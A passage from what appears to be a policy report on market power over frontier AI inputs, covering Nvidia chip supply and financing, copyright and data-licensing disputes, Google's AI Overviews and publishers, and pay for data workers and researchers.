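For now, if a customer cancelled its order, Nvidia would sell the chips to someone else. In August, Kress said that customers' forecasts implied Nvidia's sales would double in its next fiscal year, but that it could get only enough supply to grow about 70 percent. Nvidia would therefore have about 170 units to sell for every 200 demanded, so a customer with less than 15 percent of the demand could cancel everything without reducing Nvidia's sales. On the 2025 estimates above, only Microsoft had a larger share. The real shortfall is probably smaller, because customers may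 exaggerate their plans in a shortage to get a bigger allocation, but Nvidia is confident enough in demand that it is raising prices in early 2027.

Nvidia is raising its prices partly because memory has become much more expensive. It expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 percent around the end of 2026, then recover slightly once the higher prices take effect. Nvidia buys huge amounts of memory but has been unable to stop its three main suppliers from charging more. Its own customers are in much the same position when Nvidia raises its prices.

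Large customers get some concessions. Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers pay slightly less per chip than the average buyer. Nvidia has also given some customers with strong credit ratings more time to pay for large orders. This is a small concession, since at 5 percent annual interest, an extra 60 days to pay is equivalent to a discount of 0.8 percent.

Amazon's cloud business is adding 2 million Nvidia chips over two years, ending in mid-2028. An order that large makes Nvidia's future sales more certain, which may be worth a discount, but it also secures Amazon's place in the queue. The order's size alone therefore doesn't show who conceded more.

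Buyers could gain the upper hand quickly if demand fell. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, about 13 times what it cost Nvidia to make everything it sold that quarter. If AI companies cut their orders, Nvidia would still owe much of this money, and a customer willing to take a million unsold chips could demand a large discount.

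While the shortage lasts, stronger buyers would do little to help anyone else. In Demirer and Rubens's model, a stronger buyer can raise output by forcing down a powerful seller's price. But Nvidia's output depends on how many components it can get, so a lower price would mostly move profit from Nvidia to the hyperscalers.

The shortage also affects who would pay for oversight. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $50,000 for a chip that Nvidia sells for $40,000, and a new reporting rule costs the buyer $100 per chip. The buyer would still want the chip and could not make Nvidia cover the $100, so the buyer would pay it. If chips became plentiful and Nvidia had to compete for orders, Nvidia might have to cover part of it.

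Epoch AI reports that developers that rent AI chips have faced rising prices too, with the hourly price up by about 30 percent in early 2026. In the same period Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, a direct competitor, up to $15 billion a year for all of one data center and part of another. That is more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its cloud computing in 2025.

### Chips that buyers design themselves

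Google has its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Both companies can threaten to use more of their own chips, much as hospitals got better drug prices because they could switch suppliers.

These chips already provide a large share of AI computing. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, according to Epoch AI, which thinks they made up about half of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025. Google's TPUs are also cheap. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on them in 2025. If Google supplied 9 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, it spent about $17 billion on Nvidia products over roughly the same period. Google therefore probably spent more on Nvidia products than on TPUs, even though TPUs made it the world's largest owner of AI computing. The comparison makes TPUs look somewhat cheaper than they are,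 because the Nvidia figure includes networking equipment and the TPU figure leaves out Google's design costs.

Google still buys chips from Nvidia, which shows that its threat to switch to its own TPUs has limits. Many cloud customers want Nvidia chips because their software already runs on them. One industry analyst has also claimed that Google had to buy Nvidia chips in large quantities because it could not get enough TPUs. If so, the shortage weakens Google's threat to switch.

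There is little sign so far that custom chips have pushed down Nvidia's prices. Its gross margin rose from 73.4 to 74.8 percent in the year to October 2026. Google and Amazon may have obtained discounts, but Nvidia does not publish what each customer pays, and its overall gross margin would not reveal them. Custom chips may also have stopped Nvidia from raising prices further.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also designing chips. In August, OpenAI said that its first, Jalapeño, was better than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, replied on the earnings call that many such chips only run finished models and only serve one cloud or service, while Nvidia's can handle every stage of AI development in any cloud. He had an interest in saying so, but a lab that rents from five cloud companies does benefit from a chip they all offer.

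Anthropic may be the clearest case of a buyer with leverage over a chip seller, in this case Amazon. By Epoch AI's figures, if Trainium2 supplied half of Anthropic's computing, Anthropic was using about 58 percent of Amazon's deployed Trainium2 capacity. Amazon would struggle to replace a customer of that size, especially with companies whose software runs on Nvidia chips. Anthropic would also struggle to move half of its work elsewhere during a shortage, so each depends heavily on the other.

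Custom chips make purchases harder to check. Nvidia's invoices don't cover Google's TPUs, so a regulator would need records from Broadcom, which supplies them. If a developer designed a chip and used it only in its own data centers, the factory that made it might hold the only independent record of how many were made.

### When the seller finances the buyer

Nvidia also pays for part of its customers' growth. By August 2026 it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI developers, most of it recently. Nvidia (2026) reported buying $42.4 billion of shares in companies of all kinds in the six months to July. It has also announced plans with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure, though they had not yet signed final agreements.

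OpenAI is the largest beneficiary that Nvidia has named. Nvidia has secured land, power and buildings in Ohio for a site where OpenAI will use 4.25 gigawatts of Nvidia computing. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts. Nvidia expects to earn $40 billion per gigawatt from its newest systems, so those commitments could be worth up to $480 billion, slightly more than Nvidia's annual revenue at its current rate. Nvidia will provide credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts for another developer, which it did not name.

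Nvidia helps neoclouds in a different way. Lenders usually want proof that a new data center will have a paying tenant for many years. Nvidia can provide this by guaranteeing a minimum income from part of the building, in return for a share of the rent above that minimum. Suppose the minimum is $100 million a year and Nvidia's share of the excess is 20 percent. If tenants pay $150 million, Nvidia receives $10 million on top of what it earned from selling the chips. If they pay only $70 million, Nvidia covers the missing $30 million.

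Critics call such deals circular, because Nvidia's money can return to it as sales. Nvidia is probably spending some of its profit this way to keep developers from depending entirely on Google and Amazon, which want them to use TPUs and Trainium. It is less likely that Nvidia is in a weak position and must lend customers money to make a sale, because chips are scarce and it could sell the same ones to richer companies.

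Financing can still be a hidden discount. If a developer buys $10 billion of chips and Nvidia pays the developer $2 billion for shares worth $1.5 billion, the chips effectively cost the developer $9.5 billion. So far Nvidia has not obviously overpaid. It recorded $23.7 billion in gains on its shareholdings in the first half of its fiscal year, though these included gains on shares in companies other than AI developers and could disappear if share prices fell.

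Kress expects developers that rely on Nvidia's financial support to account for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in the next fiscal year. That would be around $180 billion if Nvidia's sales grow as forecast. These developers need Nvidia's money as well as its chips, so they have little bargaining power today. But if one of them got into trouble, Nvidia could not easily refuse to renegotiate, because the developer's failure would lose it sales, investments and perhaps guarantee payments.

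This also weakens Nvidia as an enforcer. If a government ordered it to stop supplying a developer that broke safety rules, Nvidia would damage its own investment by complying, so it would have almost as much reason as the developer to fight the order. But an investor and guarantor also learns a great deal about a customer's plans. Nvidia knows roughly how much computing capacity OpenAI intends to add by 2030, which a regulator could not learn from records of past sales.

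### What a regulator could see and enforce

If a regulator required the five hyperscalers to list their AI chips and where they were, five reports would cover most of the world's AI computing. The lists would show who could train a large model, but not who was doing it. Shutting down an owner's machines would also be a crude remedy, because the same data centers serve banks, shops and other businesses that have done nothing wrong.

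Regulating chip owners could help governments change the chips themselves. Suppose a government wanted AI chips to report their location. No hyperscaler except perhaps Microsoft could threaten Nvidia with lost sales if it refused to add the feature, but a law barring all of them from buying chips without it would give them that power collectively. If hyperscale customers make up 55 percent of demand, Nvidia would have only 90 of the 200 units of demand left, and could sell little more than half of the 170 it could supply. Regulating Nvidia directly would be simpler, but when the chipmaker is foreign, buyers in the United States are easier to reach.

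OpenAI and Anthropic together use 48 percent of the five developers' computing, and know-your-customer duties on cloud companies would reveal most of what they use. Each now rents from at least four cloud companies, so the regulator would have to add up those companies' reports. The regulator should also ask about models that cloud companies host and sell themselves. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft may have used up to a quarter as much computing as OpenAI did in 2025 to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. OpenAI's rental records would probably not include that computing.

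Most of the other 52 percent is not rented from an outside company. Google DeepMind gets its chips from Google, so there are no invoices showing how many it uses. That is why the top of Epoch AI's estimated range for DeepMind is two and a half times the bottom. If Google moved chips from advertising to DeepMind, the lab could double its computing without anyone buying or renting anything. Outsiders would learn of the change only if Google were required to report how it divides its chips. A regulator that wanted to stop a training run at DeepMind would have to order Google to do it, because the lab has no separate supplier that could cut it off.

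## Data: when a license gives anyone a hold

Developers cannot train models without getting chips, but they have trained many models on books and articles without the owners' permission. A data license can work as a chokepoint only if the law requires developers to get permission or the owner can keep them from getting a copy. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes the terms can use the data without a license.

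### When a developer needs permission

Fair use, a doctrine in American copyright law, permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the type of work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They decide case by case, and two federal judges in San Francisco took different approaches to AI training in the same week of June 2025.

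In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on their books. The judge considered the training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated copies in a central library, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. He held that the training was fair use, as was scanning books Anthropic had bought, but that keeping the pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta even though it had trained its Llama models on pirated books. But he stressed that the authors suing Meta had offered too little evidence, and suggested that others might win by showing that a flood of AI-written books would hurt sales of their own.

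*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims about pirated books, and that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The settlement covered roughly half a million books, at about $3,000 each. Buying that many books at $20 each would have cost $10 million, and under the ruling Anthropic could then have scanned them and trained on them without asking anyone. A bookseller sets no conditions on what a developer builds, how it tests the result or whom it tells, so a developer that buys books this way owes the authors nothing further.

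In September 2026 a federal appeals court sided with an owner of data. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first American appellate ruling on AI training and fair use. Ross Intelligence, a startup, had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. Contractors wrote about 25,000 practice memos to teach it which passages were relevant. They based many of the memos' questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair use, because its purpose was highly similar to Westlaw's and Ross hoped to compete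 with Westlaw directly.

Few developers of general-purpose models compete with their sources as directly as Ross did. Ross's system also didn't generate text, and headnotes are less creative than novels, as Jahner (2026) noted before the ruling in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect to test its reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court protected too much by misapplying the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

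Mills reads the ruling much more broadly, as denying fair use wherever a market for licenses exists or is emerging. That goes well beyond the reasons the court gave in summarizing its decision. But if other courts adopted this reading, developers would need licenses for most professionally produced text. Each license a rich developer signed would also help prove that a market existed, making it harder for a poorer developer to train without paying.

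On September 1, 2026, the Trump administration's Justice Department told the New York judge hearing the combined copyright cases against OpenAI that training on copyrighted works is fair use. The department wants courts to judge a model's outputs separately from its training (Sag, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). It also argued that requiring paid licenses would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). It called the theory that AI-written works could harm authors by flooding the market "deeply flawed" (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). The filing does not bind the judge. It surprised key federal agencies, according to *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026).

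European Union law gives copyright owners more control. Developers may copy works they can lawfully access, but they need permission if the owner has reserved its rights. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the American filing with Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act, which states that anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU should respect these reservations, wherever the training took place. Recitals guide judges but create no duties, so a developer that trained in California could still argue that it doesn't have to respect them.

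As of November 5, 2026, American courts had not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). For now, an American developer that signs a license is often paying to avoid a lawsuit it might have won.

### Who buys licenses

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 data deals that companies announced or other public sources described. Of these, 26 were for news, 16 for images, 15 for academic work and 14 for user posts on online platforms.

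| Feature | Deals out of 73 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI was the buyer | 24 |
| Google was the buyer | 6 |
| Perplexity was the buyer | 3 |
| Nobody disclosed the buyer | 8 |
| Public sources gave an amount | 16 |
| The deal mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the data | 6 |

If every deal counts equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for buyers is between 1,200 and 2,200. It would be near the top of that range only if OpenAI were behind all eight deals with an undisclosed buyer. Data buyers may therefore be no more concentrated than frontier developers in general. Shares of spending could be very different, and the index leaves out any company that never announces its deals.

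The deals with known amounts came to $677.3 million, counting the low end wherever a source gave a range. Only one of the six revenue-sharing deals had a public figure, $2,500. Reddit had agreed to licenses worth $203 million by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Jia and colleagues conclude that most of the value goes to aggregators, companies that collect other people's work. That is probably right for platforms like Reddit but less certain for publishers, because they can share license income with their writers without announcing it.

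These license fees are small next to the cost of computing. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, agreed to license its journalism to OpenAI for roughly $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, or 0.3 percent of OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025. A regulator trying to identify frontier developers would learn far more from their cloud spending than from their data licenses.

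The prices also don't show whether buyers underpaid. Each large license is negotiated privately, and the same archive might be worth $10 million to one developer and $100 million to another. Jia and colleagues note that some deals were also under litigation, so part of the price may have been for dropping a claim.

### Why strong property rights may not be enough

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, find that creators would be underpaid even if courts decided that developers always need a license, because the AI firm has buyer power. Their analysis assumes there is no difficulty in negotiating with millions of owners, which is the usual worry about licensing.

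Their basic model is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The AI firm sets the prices it will pay for content, and creators then decide how much effort to put in. The firm can predict their response, so it marks down its prices as any single buyer would, and creators reduce both the quality and the quantity of their work.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, each unit of quality is worth 100 to the AI firm and costs the creator 1 more to produce than the one before. The creator has no other income from the work and keeps adding quality until the next unit costs as much as the firm pays for it.

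| Arrangement | Price per unit | Units of quality | AI firm gains | Creator gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm may copy for free | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Creator owns the rights, firm sets the price | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Intermediary sets a price and gives a fixed rebate of 3,000 | 100 | 100 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

In this example, strong property rights are far better than none but produce only half of the best possible quality. The first row is too pessimistic for most real creators, because they also earn money from readers. It is more realistic for creators whose readers now get the same information from an AI model. Traffic to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell significantly after ChatGPT and similar models appeared.

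Dai and colleagues also find an "originality penalty". In their economic model, creators of unusual work are underpaid the most, compared with what would be best for society. An AI firm prefers representative data, which resembles a lot of other content and so helps its AI model with many requests. A standard guide to Paris overlaps with hundreds of others, while an unusual essay about one street may not. If both writers ought to receive 100, the market might pay the guide's author 60 and the essayist 40. The overlap between works affects how the underpayment is divided among creators, but it does not increase the total, because the firm already allows for overlap when setting prices.

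The effects could build up over time. In a second version of the model, people use AI to help them write, and the firm trains its next AI on that writing. As the AI improves, people rely on it more and their writing becomes more alike, which makes later versions worse even though the firm keeps buying new human writing. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision". The prediction is theoretical, and frontier models have so far continued to improve.

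The proposed remedy is an intermediary that negotiates for all creators at once. The AI firm pays it a fixed sum plus an amount that depends on the creators' effort, and the intermediary pays creators the same way. The fixed sum can also go to the firm, like the rebate in the table's last row, so that the firm accepts a per-unit price high enough to get the best work from creators. The intermediary divides the money according to what each creator adds to the total benefit, so original work is no longer discounted the most.

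This solution assumes that the intermediary knows how much every work contributes, which nobody can currently measure for a large model trained on millions of documents. Dai and colleagues also leave out conflicts between the intermediary and the creators it represents, but a real intermediary might favor its largest members or keep too much of the money. They describe their proposal as a benchmark, not a finished policy. The underpayment would be smaller if several developers competed for the same work.

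### Google and the publishers

Google may not have to pay publishers for the website material its AI Overviews use to answer questions at the top of the search page. Singh (2026), in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, argues that publishers cannot realistically refuse Google this use, a claim she has developed with the economist Fiona Scott Morton. A publisher can block other AI developers' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, without losing search traffic. But Google uses the same crawlers for search and AI, so a publisher that blocks them could lose traffic from a search engine that handles 89.2 percent of general queries.

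However, since 2023 Google has let websites keep their content out of training for its Gemini models without affecting their place in search. This setting did not cover AI Overviews, which Google treats as part of search.

Estimates of the traffic publishers have lost to AI Overviews range from about 25 percent to about 50 percent for some publishers or types of search. Suppose a website gets 1,000 visits a day from Google and AI Overviews cut that to 750. It would lose the remaining 750 if it left Google, so it stays and receives nothing for its content. Even a right to stay in search while opting out of AI Overviews might not help much, because Google could usually answer the same question from other websites. The lost 250 visits would return only if enough publishers opted out together. A publisher of exclusive reporting would have more to gain from opting out alone.

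Three lawsuits over Google's use of publishers' content have failed in the same federal court. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed a case by two newspaper publishers in March 2026, and cases by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, on September 30. Chegg and Penske argued that Google used its dominance to force them to trade content for search traffic. Mehta replied that publishers had only an expectation of traffic, and "an expectation is not an agreement" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*).

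The publishers also argued that Google had tied two products, as a shop might refuse to sell a printer without its own ink. Mehta found that Google had not promised any particular amount of traffic, and he saw search and its AI features as a single product. In the newspaper case, he said that Google was the buyer of the allegedly tied product, whereas ordinary tying law concerns sellers.

Singh proposes basing the next case on that remark. She argues that Google obtains publishers' content for two distinct uses, search and AI, and that its monopsony power over publishers lets it insist on both. She wants the government to bring the case because she thinks antitrust agencies are better equipped than publishers to pursue a new claim on this scale.

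The theory faces at least two difficulties. A court that sees search and AI Overviews as one product may also see indexing and AI as one use of the content. And if copyright law lets Google use the content without permission, Google doesn't need to buy a license, and the competitive price might be zero even with ten rival search engines. Google also argues that it has no duty to index publishers' content on the terms they prefer. But other AI developers pay publishers, and Google has begun a pilot that pays roughly 100 of them, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026). These payments suggest that the content has some value to AI developers, but they may also reflect a wish to avoid lawsuits and regulation.

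Chegg and Penske can still appeal, and Mehta's ruling doesn't decide whether Google infringed their copyrights. He wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to the publishers, but that antitrust law could not replace legislation on the economic harm that innovation may cause.

Regulators abroad have made more progress. In June 2026, British regulators ordered Google to let publishers restrict its use of their content, and Google announced an opt-out from its AI search features, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of online content for AI in December 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that the Commission has since asked publishers whether the opt-out is useful to them, with answers due by August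 28. Five French publishers' groups then added evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France in July. Google could face a fine of up to 10 percent of its global annual revenue, according to Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026).

A French press association has asked the national competition authority to make Google pay, after a July ruling against Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). In 2019, well before AI Overviews existed, Brazil's competition authority opened an inquiry into Google's use of news content.

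The British order is a modest success for regulating through a large buyer. One order to one company changed the terms for every publisher in the country, which would have been impossible if publishers had supplied hundreds of search engines. But the regulator used the order to help suppliers and learned nothing about how safe Google's models are.

### Bargaining over more than money

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and other information producers negotiate with AI developers as groups. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition among sellers tends to push its price toward zero. If two newspapers report the same trial and a developer needs only one account, each would rather take $1,000 than nothing, and the developer can get them to underbid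 each other. An organization that represented both newspapers could refuse a low offer.

The groups would negotiate limits on how developers may use models, requirements to report on data use, and future payments. They could be joint ventures within an industry, or trusted organizations that members of the public let control their data. Their members would also need to stop developers from getting the same information elsewhere.

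Competing businesses that agree on a price usually break antitrust law, even when they face a much larger buyer. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask competition authorities for "safe harbor" rules that would permit some joint bargaining, and suggest that American states might also be able to authorize it. They ask AI safety advocates to support joint bargaining because it would spread power more widely. They also expect that developers that worked closely with data producers would predict their models' harms more easily.

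They doubt that governments can oversee AI companies alone, because the companies have political influence and countries struggle to coordinate their rules. A contract can avoid some of these problems. A group of scientific publishers could require a developer to name every model trained on its journals, report serious accidents, and give an auditor access. That contract could bind a lab that spends $3 billion and has no revenue, which the FRONTIER Act would not require to be audited. It could also bind a developer in another country that wanted the journals enough to sign.

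Data producers would have to pay for these safety terms, however, by accepting lower license fees. Suppose an archive would add $100 million to the value of a developer's model, but free substitutes would add $80 million. A license is then worth at most $20 million to the developer. If an audit clause costs the developer $5 million, it will pay the producers no more than $15 million, so they bear the whole cost of a protection that benefits everyone. The developer could also offer them slightly more to drop the clause. Most members of a writers' group would probably accept, unless a law required the clause in every license.

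Enforcement is also weaker than under a safety law. Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and a publisher that discovered a breach might prefer a larger fee to a lawsuit. A publisher can stop supplying new data, but it can't take back what a model has already learned. A court might order the developer to destroy the model, but probably only for a serious breach.

Legislators can require the same reporting whether or not a developer licenses its data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary covers free and purchased data as well as licensed data, although a regulator would learn less from it than from an audit.

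### Getting data without a license

Producers can demand more when developers can't easily find a substitute for a license. The cheapest substitute is scraping, the automatic copying of web pages. Website owners can ask crawler operators to stay away, but the operators can ignore the request. Paywalls and logins are harder to get past, and the law may add protection. Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 partly for allegedly circumventing such barriers, according to Mills. Even a complete block would not remove the copies that developers made years ago.

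Developers can also train on synthetic data, meaning text or images that other models produced. A developer might license an archive, train one model on it, and use that model to generate training data for the next. Unless the contract covered that data, the next model could benefit from the archive without falling under the license. Chinese developers that collected the outputs of American models through fraudulent accounts had no contract with the publishers whose work those models were trained on.

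Poor records make these indirect uses hard to trace. Jia and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70 percent lacked license information. When license information was given, it was wrong more than half the time. A regulator could not reliably use such records to trace a model back to the owners of its training data.

The largest companies can also get data from their own users. Google, Meta, Adobe, Snap and X have all changed their terms of service in ways that affect how they may use what people post, despite a warning from the Federal Trade Commission that such changes could be deceptive. Individual users rarely negotiate, and few leave a popular service because of a new clause. A producers' group that withheld its archives would therefore do the most damage to a developer without a large platform and the least to Google and Meta. A regulator that relied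 on licenses would likewise have the least hold over those two, which are among the companies it would most need to supervise.

Licenses matter more when the data is current. A model that looks up today's news before answering needs new articles every day, so the product would suffer immediately if a publisher stopped supplying them. This gives publishers bargaining power, which they could use to renegotiate terms each time a contract expired. But withdrawing the news would not make the underlying model less able to write malicious software or deceive its developer.

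Specialized data can also be hard to replace. Ross could freely use about ten million court opinions, but its contractors still relied on Westlaw's headnotes because they made it easy to frame questions. If a dangerous capability depended on a few private collections, such as unpublished laboratory results, their owners could refuse to license them or screen applicants first. That would give a regulator a way to control that capability, but not frontier AI as a whole.

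### What licenses cost a small developer

Compulsory licenses would be much harder to afford for a developer with a small budget. Ten licenses at News Corp's price would cost $500 million a year, which is about 3 percent of what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, but half the annual budget of a lab spending $3 billion over three years. Renting the computing for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would have cost around $8 million, and one year of a single license would have cost about six times that.

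A publisher could charge small developers less than large ones, and would often earn more that way than by losing the sale. But it might not bother to negotiate with hundreds of startups when a few large developers provide most of the income. A startup without a license would then have to do without the data or risk a lawsuit.

A lawsuit alone can end a company. Ross shut down its service in early 2021, blaming the cost of the case, four years before a court ruled that its copying was not fair use. Thomson Reuters used the same headnotes to train its own AI search tool. It already sold the leading product in the market Ross was trying to enter, so Ross would probably have struggled to get a license at any price.

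Exclusive licenses could also shut out rivals when the data's owner doesn't compete with them. Suppose a leading developer would earn $100 million from a medical AI product if it alone had a hospital archive. If a rival had the archive too, the leader would earn $60 million and the rival $20 million. The leader would pay up to $40 million extra for exclusivity, while the rival would pay at most $20 million for access, so the owner makes more by selling to the leader alone. The license shuts out the rival only if the archive has no good substitute. Many owners prefer to sell to several developers. Reddit, for example, has licensed its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI.

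The danger to small developers is a reason to be cautious about using licenses for oversight, but it doesn't require letting everyone copy for free. A fee based on revenue would cost a startup little until it had sales, whereas a flat fee is due from the start. Compulsory flat fees could also make the triggers used to identify large developers less accurate. Three years of those ten licenses would cost $1.5 billion, enough to meet the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test even if the developer bought no chips.

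American music licensing shows how the law can keep a powerful group of sellers open to small buyers. ASCAP and BMI together license the public performance of most songs, on behalf of songwriters and publishers who would otherwise compete. Under antitrust settlements that date from 1941, they must license anyone who applies, and a federal judge sets the fee if the two sides cannot agree. A similar rule for groups of data producers would bar them from making exclusive deals or selling only to the largest developers. It would also stop them from refusing a developer they considered dangerous, unless the law made an exception for developers that had failed a safety check.

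## Researchers and data workers: who depends on whom

Unlike chips and archives, workers can quit, and they can tell outsiders what their employer is doing. A regulator might learn more about a developer's models from one engineer than from all of the developer's invoices. How freely workers speak depends partly on how easily their employer could replace them. Data workers are numerous and mostly easy to replace, while developers offer millions of dollars a year to the few researchers who can improve frontier models.

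### Pay on Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where employers post small jobs such as tagging an image. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, measured how strongly workers there respond to pay. They found a supply elasticity of about 0.1, so an employer that cuts pay by 10 percent loses only about 1 percent of its workers.

In their working paper, Dube and colleagues (2018) first used records of about 645,000 batches of tasks, which they and an earlier researcher had copied from the site between 2014 and 2017. If workers care about pay, better-paid batches should fill faster, but better-paid tasks may also be harder, which would hide the effect. To account for this, they trained one machine learning model to predict a batch's pay from its description, size and time limit, and another to predict how long it would stay on the site. They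 then checked whether batches that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted. These batches did fill faster, but an extra 10 percent in pay shortened their time on the site by only about 0.8 percent.

The second method reused five experiments, most of them run for other purposes, in which researchers had varied pay at random. In one, 1,800 workers received an offer to judge whether a product review was positive or negative. Of the 600 who could earn 3 cents, 357 accepted, compared with 371 of the 600 who could earn 5 cents. Raising pay by two-thirds therefore attracted 4 percent more workers. In another, about half the workers accepted a task that paid nothing. The average elasticity across the five experiments was 0.14.

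With an elasticity of 0.1, the markdown formula gives a value-to-pay ratio of 1 + 1/0.1 = 11, so workers would receive about 9 percent of what an extra task is worth. Dube and colleagues use a more detailed formula that separates attracting workers from keeping them, and conclude that workers receive less than 20 percent of the value they produce if requesters use all their market power.

That condition may well be false. Taken literally, the 9 percent figure means that a requester paying 5 cents for a judgment about a review must value it at 55 cents. If the judgment were worth only 10 cents, the requester could halve its pay, lose about 7 percent of its workers and still gain overall. Requesters may avoid cutting pay out of fairness or because they want careful work, as other employers seem to, or they may never have tried paying less. The experiments also measured only immediate reactions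 to single tasks. A worker might accept one badly paid task but leave the site after a month of them. The study is therefore good evidence that requesters have a lot of freedom over pay, but it doesn't reliably show how much value they keep.

Dube and colleagues suspect that requesters have this freedom because workers have different tastes and struggle to compare tasks, since the site did not let them sort by actual hourly pay. They don't think a shortage of requesters explains it, although they cite an estimate that a tenth of requesters post over 98 percent of the tasks. If they are right, a website that made tasks easier to compare could reduce requesters' power even if the number of requesters stayed the same.

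### Annotation firms and expert contractors

Frontier developers now buy much of their human data from annotation firms, which recruit the workers and sell finished examples. Buyer power can therefore arise both when a developer negotiates with an annotation firm and when the firm sets its workers' pay.

Scale AI, one of the best-known annotation firms, shows how much such a company can depend on a few developers. In 2025 Meta hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and bought a large stake in it. Google, then Scale AI's largest client, and OpenAI ended their contracts because they worried that Meta would see their proprietary information, according to *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don’t Exit* (Siegel Singh, 2026). An annotation firm with five clients of equal size loses 40 percent of its income if two of them leave, and its workers lose jobs over a dispute they had no part in.

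Google's and OpenAI's worry also suggests that annotation firms could help with oversight. A firm that supplies several developers knows what each is trying to teach its models. A sudden order for thousands of expert answers about viruses, for example, would interest a regulator long before the resulting model was finished. But if such orders led to inspections, developers could move the work in-house or have other models write the answers.

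Many of the newer data workers are lawyers, doctors and other specialists. Mercor, a firm that recruits them, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. A lawyer who can return to legal practice would probably respond to a pay cut much more than someone choosing between 3-cent tasks. Less specialized annotators often work full days for one firm. They have more to lose from a pay cut than Mechanical Turk workers, but may have fewer other jobs to move to. The old estimate of 0.1 is therefore a weak guide to either group. To measure the real figure, annotation firms would have to vary pay at random and publish the results.

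Data workers can report abuse, low pay or alarming requests. They can say less about what a developer does with their answers, because they usually work outside the company and may not know which developer they are working for.

### Why a few employers pay researchers so much

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist in early 2025, repeats one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number was already growing, but standout researchers could earn $5 million or more a year. Truth on the Market's *Gotta Catch ’Em All?* mentions later reports of pay packages of at least $100 million.

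*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) explains that higher pay can't quickly increase the number of qualified researchers, because learning the work takes years. The total supply is therefore inelastic in the short term, but the supply to each employer may still be elastic. If there are 100 qualified researchers and five labs want 30 each, the labs will bid up pay until they want only 100 in total. A lab that then offered less than the others would soon lose researchers to them.

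Researchers move between companies. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that in a single month of 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Four co-founders of the startup Thinking Machines left within a year, and Meta spent heavily on recruits, several of whom quickly left.

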